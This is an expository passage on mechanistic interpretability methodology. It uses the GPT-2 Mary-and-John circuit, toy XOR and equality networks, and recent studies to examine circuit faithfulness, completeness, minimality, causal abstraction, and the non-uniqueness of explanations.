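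Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that would let their evidence single out one causal explanation. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In a second audit of 30 papers, between 19 and 26, depending on the coding rule, offered a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, in place of such assumptions. These counts are rough because Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random, and the coders in the second audit read only abstracts and often disagreed.

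Based on the audit, Lin and Liu propose that papers making causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. This proposal does not depend on the audit's exact counts. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant one.

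## What a circuit is, and when it is faithful, complete and minimal

To check whether the GPT-2 circuit contains every relevant pathway, researchers need an exact definition of a circuit and a way to run one by itself. They start from the network's computational graph, in which each node computes something and each edge carries a result from one node to another. A circuit is a subgraph, or subset of these nodes and edges, that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour.

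The graph of the XOR network consists of the two inputs, the neurons A and B, the output, and six edges. One circuit in it is x₁ → A → output, which is enough to compute the output when x₂ is always 0.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a circuit's nodes depend partly on the level of detail the researcher chooses. They can be whole layers, attention heads, neurons or features. A head may carry several kinds of information, so a list of heads doesn't show which kind matters. A circuit made of features is more specific, but researchers first have to find the directions that represent those features.

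Edges add a claim about which component uses which result. Suppose we keep every node of the XOR network but replace the value that B receives from x₂ with 0. This has the same effect as setting B to 0, yet the damaged network has the same list of nodes as the original.

### The circuit for Mary and John

The usual tests for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier example in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

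A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that carries it out:

- **Duplicate-token heads** work at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route.
- **S-inhibition heads** bring this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
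- **Name-mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative name-mover heads** lower the score of the name they attend to.
- **Backup name-mover heads** copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. This average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, and removes which name occurred twice. They left the layers of neurons in place, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute. The model could not do the task without the layers of neurons after the first.

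### Three criteria and an OR gate

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, F(C) that of the circuit, and C∖K the circuit with the nodes in K also knocked out. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every node v in C, there is some K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

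Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to the same damage. A network with two components that do the same job shows why this matters:

P = x, Q = x, output = min(1, P + Q)

The output is 1 if P or Q is 1. Let F be the output when x = 1, and let a knockout set a component to 0.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | Yes: F(C) = F(M) = 1 | No: without P, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 1 | Yes: removing P changes 1 to 0 |
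| P and Q | Yes | Yes: it is the whole model | Yes: each matters once the other is gone |

P alone is a circuit that performs perfectly and contains nothing unnecessary, but someone who found only P would be wrong to predict that the model fails without it.

The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. For each node, there was some K for which removing the node changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The completeness gaps were small when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst K by adding one node at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, so the circuit is not complete. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap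 was only 0.1, but even random choices of K showed that it was incomplete.

The search method can also make researchers miss components of an OR gate. If they run the network on x = 1 and damage P or Q alone, the output stays at 1, so neither seems to matter. If they start from x = 0 and restore either component to its value for x = 1, the output rises to 1, so they find both. For an AND gate, which needs both components, damaging either one reveals it, but restoring either one alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves these results, adds that either method works for components whose effects add up, and notes that most search methods rely on damage.

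### Backups and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Later work found the same kind of compensation, now called self-repair, in other models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several models, although the repair was usually slightly incomplete.

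A backup can be harder to find than Q in the OR network, because it may do nothing until something else fails. For example, let x be 0 or 1, and take

P = x, R = max(0, x − P), N = max(0, −x), output = P + R + N

While P is intact, R and N are both 0 on every input, have the same connection to the output, and can be removed without effect. But if we knock out P, R rises to x and restores the output, while N stays at 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single components in the undamaged model can fail to tell a backup from an irrelevant part.

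Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. On the IOI task, a random backup head ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result was specific to the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads did not reveal the backups, even though it did similar damage. Adding the method's selected heads to the incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

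Why would a model have backups for damage that it never suffers in use? Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups often do not switch on at all. Consider

q = c, output = 3c − 2q

When c = 1, the output is 1. Removing c takes away its direct contribution of 3, but the output falls only to 0 because q also stops subtracting 2. This can be mistaken for q making up for 2 of the 3.

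To tell the two possibilities apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal instead of just removing it. Four language models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. A dose λ of 1 left those neurons' signal as it was, 0 removed it, and −1 gave them their values from the opposite statement. A component that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, most contributions to the verdict followed a straight line:

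E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose. A negative γ means the component always opposes the signal. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses halfway between them with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

In GPT-2 small, the rule fitted seven of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test, and all seven opposed the signal. If these heads already oppose the signal in the undamaged model, a circuit that leaves them out misses part of how that model works, because they lower its score. The evidence does not rule out true backups, since three heads did not fit the rule and the directions in the larger models were a selected group.

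### Matching outputs and matching steps

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing outputs only. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the activations the explanation describes to closely match the model's at every layer. The XOR network with C and D is behaviourally faithful to the one with A and B on the four ordinary inputs, but it computes the output in different steps.

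A circuit's steps can differ from the model's, even though the circuit consists of the model's own parts, because knocking out the rest of the model changes what the remaining parts receive. One example is the circuit that contains only R in the network with P, R and N. With P knocked out, R equals x and the output is always right, so the circuit is behaviourally faithful. It is also minimal, because removing R, its only node, breaks it. But in the intact model R is always 0 and the output comes entirely from P. The circuit is therefore explanatorily unfaithful, and comparing R's activation in the circuit and in the model would show this.

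### Four strengths of minimality

Researchers often want a small circuit because it is easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four with an example in which six nodes compute simple functions of two inputs:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR (⊕) of all six nodes. Equal terms cancel, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also gives x₂ on every input.

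| Minimality | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example | What the example still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi | Removing some node breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | Removing v₂ and v₃, or v₄ and v₅ |
| Local | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing v₂ and v₃ together |
| Subset | Removing any set of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ | A smaller circuit elsewhere |
| Cardinal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | Nothing smaller |

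Stronger forms of minimality take more tests to check. Hadad and colleagues show that a search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, while their search for a locally minimal circuit may need a number of tests that grows with the square of the network's size.

Checking every subset of a circuit's edges soon becomes impossible as the circuit grows. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models further so that a behaviour relied on fewer edges, then tested every subset of 19 small circuits and found that 11 contained no unnecessary edges. These results describe the retrained models, which may not work the same way as the originals. For the IOI task, the retrained model's circuit was enough to produce the behaviour but contained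 only part of the published mechanism.

Wang and colleagues' minimality differs from all four forms. In the OR network, the circuit with both P and Q meets their criterion, but it isn't even quasi-minimal, since removing either component leaves it faithful. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore discard one of them. To avoid this, a researcher can search for the smallest complete circuit, which here contains both.

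### How the ablation changes the score

The same circuit can get a different score when the replacement values change. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation, including whether to replace nodes or edges, which values to use instead, and at which words. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same choices.

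The IOI circuit's 87% score came from replacing heads with averages at the words where the circuit did not include them. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing the heads outside the circuit at every word. Replacing edges instead of heads raised it. When edges were replaced at particular words, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best fits what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

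The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for the IOI circuit, and wide variation between sentences. Scores far from 100% also occur for circuits made of features. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reported one circuit with 348% of its model's logit difference and another with 7%.

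Some of this variation reflects a real difference in what is being tested. Miller and colleagues examined a small Tracr network, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The edge seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential when the value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task. All three search methods they tried recovered the reference circuit perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation as that circuit.

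Faithfulness scores can depend on the ablation, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the scores also often rank circuits incorrectly. They ran four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks, including IOI, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

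These figures come from replacing activations with values from other prompts, both for the score and for the test on new prompts. In this setup, the average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was less than 2 percentage points. With all methods combined, 18% of pairs were misranked, compared with 41% when the score replaced activations with zeros. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because the test on new prompts still used values from other prompts.

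Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, the change in what the retained components receive. They selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, the better circuit ranked higher under some choice of signals, including on new prompts. This is good evidence that the altered context can determine the ranking. It doesn't show that the higher-ranked circuit is the real mechanism, because "better" here refers only to outputs, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute.

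The reference value can even hide the difference between a circuit and a random set of heads. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which is positive when the model prefers the right label. In Qwen3-4B, this margin was about 1.14 with rare-word labels. They then kept only certain heads at the final position, where the model answers, and replaced the others.

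| Heads kept | Others replaced with averages over ordinary text | Others replaced with values from matching prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed circuit | −0.79 | 0.67 |
| Random heads | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.82 | 0.19 |

The circuit had 67 heads in the first test and 79 in the second. Averages over ordinary text differed so much from the heads' usual outputs here that the later layers could not work normally, whichever heads remained. A failed test of this kind is therefore evidence against a circuit only if random sets of heads do clearly better or worse.

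Gao and Gao later enlarged the circuit to 189 heads, and its margin exceeded the intact model's by 1.26, partly because many of the heads left out lower the margin. They take the higher margin as a sign that the circuit is complete. But Wang and colleagues' formula is based on the size of the difference between the two margins, even when the circuit's is higher. By that measure the larger circuit is less faithful, with a difference of 1.26 compared with 0.47 for the smaller one.

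### What the criteria can establish

A faithfulness score supports a claim about particular conditions. For the IOI circuit, the claim is that 26 heads preserve 87% of the average logit difference on sentences of this type when the other heads are held at their averages over three-name sentences. The claim is stronger if random sets of 26 heads do much worse and if other reasonable ablations give similar results. Hadad and colleagues can prove such a claim for a whole range of inputs instead of only sampled ones, at least for small image models.

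Completeness is easier to refute than to confirm. A single subset K with a large gap shows that the circuit is missing something, but small gaps on even a thousand random subsets don't rule out an untested subset with a large one. If a circuit is minimal, each of its parts can matter, but a different circuit might work equally well. To show that the model takes the steps the explanation describes, researchers also have to compare activations inside the circuit with those in the intact model and test what information each component carries.

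Researchers can also use the explanation to predict a failure. The IOI circuit finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues expected it to make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the increase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

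## When a network implements an algorithm, and whether only one account can be right

Wang and colleagues describe their GPT-2 circuit as carrying out a simple algorithm for finding the right name. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are criteria for judging the circuit, but they don't settle what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Philosophers found that a natural answer, that we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's steps, is far too easy to satisfy. They examined it long before anyone applied it to language models.

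### The rock and the lamp

Suppose a program switches a lamp on or off each time someone presses a button. If the lamp starts on and someone presses the button at the first and third steps but not the second, its states are on, off, off, on. A rock warming in the sun passes through 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we translate 10 and 13 degrees as "on" and 11 and 12 as "off", the rock has gone through the same states in the same order.

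Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system implements almost any program in this loose sense. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. These are called triviality arguments. If they are right, someone who says that a brain or a network implements an algorithm has told us nothing about it.

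David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the translation must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If nobody had pressed the button at the first step, the lamp would have stayed on, but the rock would still have warmed to 11 degrees, which translates to "off". Chalmers also required the system to have a separate part for each of the program's variables, and the parts to affect one another as the variables do, so a single temperature cannot stand for a program with a thousand variables.

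### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this reply exact. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable is a function of others and a researcher can override any of them. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. L is the low-level system (the network) and H is the high-level one (the algorithm). The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. So there are two routes to the same place. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same values.

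Their example is a task that psychologists have used with infants and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs show the same relation, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With four inputs A₁ to A₄, an obvious algorithm is:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Geiger and colleagues wrote a small network for the task by hand. It has two hidden layers of four neurons:

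h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The translation sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if y is 0. It does not use the second hidden layer. The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention that combines them.

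| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Translated: B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Input (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| First input, with h₁ and h₂ from the second | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |

For the other route, run the algorithm on (1, 0, 1, 0) and set B₁ to 1. B₂ is still 0, so C becomes 0, which agrees with the last row. The same holds for every other pair of 0/1 inputs, because the second layer depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. (The −0.99 terms matter only for inputs other than 0 and 1. On (1, 0, 0.5, 0), for example, neither pair matches, but without these terms y would be 0.5 and the answer would be wrong.)

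The test requires more than matching outputs. A rival algorithm compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. On 0/1 inputs it always gives the same output as the original algorithm, since both output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the network does not implement it. All eight hidden neurons are 0 for both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), although the first and third inputs differ in the first case and match in the second. No translation of the hidden neurons could therefore recover a variable for whether those two inputs match.

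### Finding an algorithm in a trained network

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the same kind of equality task and found no group of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations. An alignment map is a reversible function that makes such a change of coordinates. To intervene on a variable, a researcher applies the map to the activations, replaces the coordinates assigned to that variable with their values from another input, applies the map in reverse, and runs the rest of the network.

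The usual way of finding the map, distributed alignment search, is itself a form of training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and adjusts the map until the network's outputs after interventions are as close as possible to the algorithm's. The measure of success on new examples is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ interventions tried

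The hand-written equality network has an IIA of 100%. IIA compares only outputs, so a high score is indirect evidence about the intermediate steps. It also counts the trained map's contribution as the network's, which turned out to be a serious problem.

### A theorem that revives the triviality argument

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, given some fairly mild assumptions. This applies to interchange interventions, the kind that researchers mostly use. The assumptions are:

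- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

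A network that computes XOR, with different hidden activations for each of its four inputs, shows how the proof works. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the map turn the activations for input k into the pair (k, k). The first number belongs to the algorithm's variable V and the second is spare. If we run input 2 with V taken from input 3, we get the pair (3, 2). No ordinary input produces a mixed pair, so the inverse map can send (3, 2) to any activations not already assigned to another pair, including ones that make the network produce any output we choose.

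Here are two different algorithms for XOR:

- V is x₁, and the output is 1 if V differs from x₂. With V from (1, 0) and the rest from (0, 1), the output should be 0.
- V is 1 if both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 if at least one input is 1 and V is 0. The same intervention should now give 1.

We map (3, 2) to activations that produce 0 to fit the first algorithm, or to activations that produce 1 to fit the second. Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, the network passes every test for whichever algorithm we chose, because the map is now a table of that algorithm's answers. The general proof does this layer by layer. It gives every coordinate a number that identifies the whole state, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.

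The theorem does not apply to the hand-written equality network, because many inputs leave all its hidden neurons at 0, which violates the second assumption. Large language models probably satisfy this assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random parameters almost surely give different activations to different inputs, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network as the map. In a small network trained on an equality task, non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA at every layer. Linear maps had given a lower IIA at the third layer than at the first, which seemed to show where the network stores its variables. Even in a network with random parameters, the most complex non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80%.

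They then tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The non-linear map reached 100% IIA on untrained models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, so the accuracy must have come from the map. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

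Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, success is guaranteed and so is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The same difficulty arose with powerful probes, and interpretability researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

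### Which maps should count?

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map approached perfect IIA only late in training and roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most complex map scored near 100% from the start. This suggests that the linear map's score reflected something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument, and they note that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy.

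Linearity is also not right for every network. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols using a vector's direction for the symbol and its order of magnitude for the position. A linear map cannot separate two symbols stored along the same line. When they wrote, they knew of no demonstration that any pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly.

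Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for, and shows that some linear maps do this in practice. In one test, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Makelov and colleagues give a similar example, in which a patch joined a disconnected neuron to a dormant one. When simple maps fail, *Parasite Features* still recommends more expressive ones, with difficult tests, because finding an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent.

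Geiger and colleagues give a different reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm found through an arbitrary map, but deny that the algorithm always explains anything. For example, suppose that in another circuit for the equality task, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁. But we can define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", and both variables then always have the right values. To set B₁ to 1, we set D₁ to 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair. If we allow such elaborate interventions, the circuit counts as implementing the pairwise algorithm, though most people would say that it works differently.

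On their view, the account lacks a connection to new cases. We rarely want to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child does the equality task with shapes and faces, and we conclude that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we were wrong about the general ability. Likewise, Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. An algorithm can support such predictions only if new inputs set its variables correctly, which is unlikely if the variables exist only under a contrived map.

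Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. When the map was trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with other names, IIA was low. But their maps did score well on ordinary test data, meaning new examples of the same kind. A researcher therefore needs to test the map on inputs that differ in some way the algorithm says is irrelevant. (Geiger and colleagues also suggest that contrived maps are hard to learn even with reversible networks. The experiments show this for only one of the three equality algorithms, the one that stores a copy of the first object.)

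This reply concedes a lot, because if the conditions for implementation are as easy to meet as Geiger and colleagues allow, the claim that a network implements a given algorithm is almost uninformative, and we have to judge the account entirely by its predictive success. But the reply does explain why an algorithm that matches a network perfectly can be a worse account of it than one that doesn't. Suppose a network answers the equality task correctly on every input but one. An algorithm with that exception written into it fits perfectly. The plain pairwise algorithm does not, but it is shorter, may predict more, and lets us describe the odd answer as a mistake.

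### Counting the explanations of one small network

Limiting the map does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, making it small enough to search exhaustively. They followed the two strategies researchers normally use.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

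One neuron can have several readings because we must choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In the XOR network with neurons A and B, A takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, A means "at least one input is 1", and if we draw it between 1 and 2, A means "both inputs are 1". The second reading fails at the next step because A and B would both count as 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs. A trained network with more neurons has many combinations of readings that avoid this contradiction.

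The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 algorithms for XOR that would fit into a network of this depth, searching through groups of neurons without rotating their activations. Both algorithms achieved an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The search found 159 perfect mappings of the two algorithms onto the network, excluding any mapping contained in another perfect one.

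They repeated the search on networks trained to compute various logic gates, with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer:

| | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit readings (median) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect mappings of algorithms (median) | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search left out the larger circuits. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

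These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues required a circuit only to reproduce the outputs, so some of the 85 may not be minimal or complete. But discarding these would not help the second strategy, where two different algorithms passed a causal test. Sun and Toneva also point out that there can be more than one map between a given network and a given algorithm.

### The same question in language models

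Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but two 2026 studies tested parts of the problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. The model has to get from the tower to France, then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Which country has the Eiffel Tower?"). In three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

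Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons usually sufficed, and sometimes one did. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

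Separate subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. When a model only slightly prefers Paris to France, many different small pushes can reverse that preference. Two subsets that can each reverse an answer may therefore be parts of one mechanism whose effects add up, rather than two complete mechanisms, and the effects in this study did roughly add up. The result still refutes the claim that a particular group of neurons is the only group responsible.

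Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could serve as evidence of it. Mahale searched for the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings, which included the type of ablation, the measure of success and the size threshold, all came from published work. About half of the combinations produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

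The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a few components in late layers. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search methods did better than chance, but not very reliably.

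Mahale's circuits usually had almost no connections in common, and their behavior agreed hardly better than chance. Two circuits that behave differently cannot both match the model, so many of them must be poor accounts. In the XOR networks, by contrast, Méloux and colleagues found many accounts that all passed the same test perfectly. Mahale's study covers one task and one small model from 2019, and nobody has shown whether newer models would give more consistent results.

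### Stricter tests, several accounts, or useful ones

If only one account can be right, the tests must be stricter. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest account will be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a wholly different explanation just because it has one more node. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out, neither of which is required by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as researchers now use it.

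Better controls would also help. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model whose removal weakened its answers to questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied between questions. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have ruled out the claim that these neurons carry information about Paris.

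Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that a score such as IIA means little without a statement of which inputs and which interventions it averages over. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping it with a probability of 0.5. The number of trials matters too. To estimate a score to within ε with 95% confidence, a simple bound requires

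n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

which is about 18,400 interventions for a margin of one percentage point. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a different calculation, which Asiaee provides. All this makes a score more trustworthy. It can't choose between two algorithms that both really score 100%.

Williams and colleagues question whether only one account can be right. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one simple activity, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither is the only correct description. They apply this view to sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. For a pluralist, this variation may just mean that coarse and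 fine divisions are useful for different things, though many researchers see it as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

Pluralism works well for compatible accounts, such as dividing the XOR network into neurons or into directions. But Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and type of explanation fixed and still found accounts that named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Knowing that explanations serve different purposes does not help someone choose between these accounts.

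It is more useful to ask whether any experiment would distinguish two rival accounts. If one circuit passes a signal through a neuron that the other leaves out, a researcher can check in the intact network whether the signal is there and whether anything depends on it. Many of the 45,543 readings are probably rivals only because the original test was so weak. If no intervention could ever distinguish two accounts, little seems to be lost by keeping both. They may be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, an example Méloux and colleagues give, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations.

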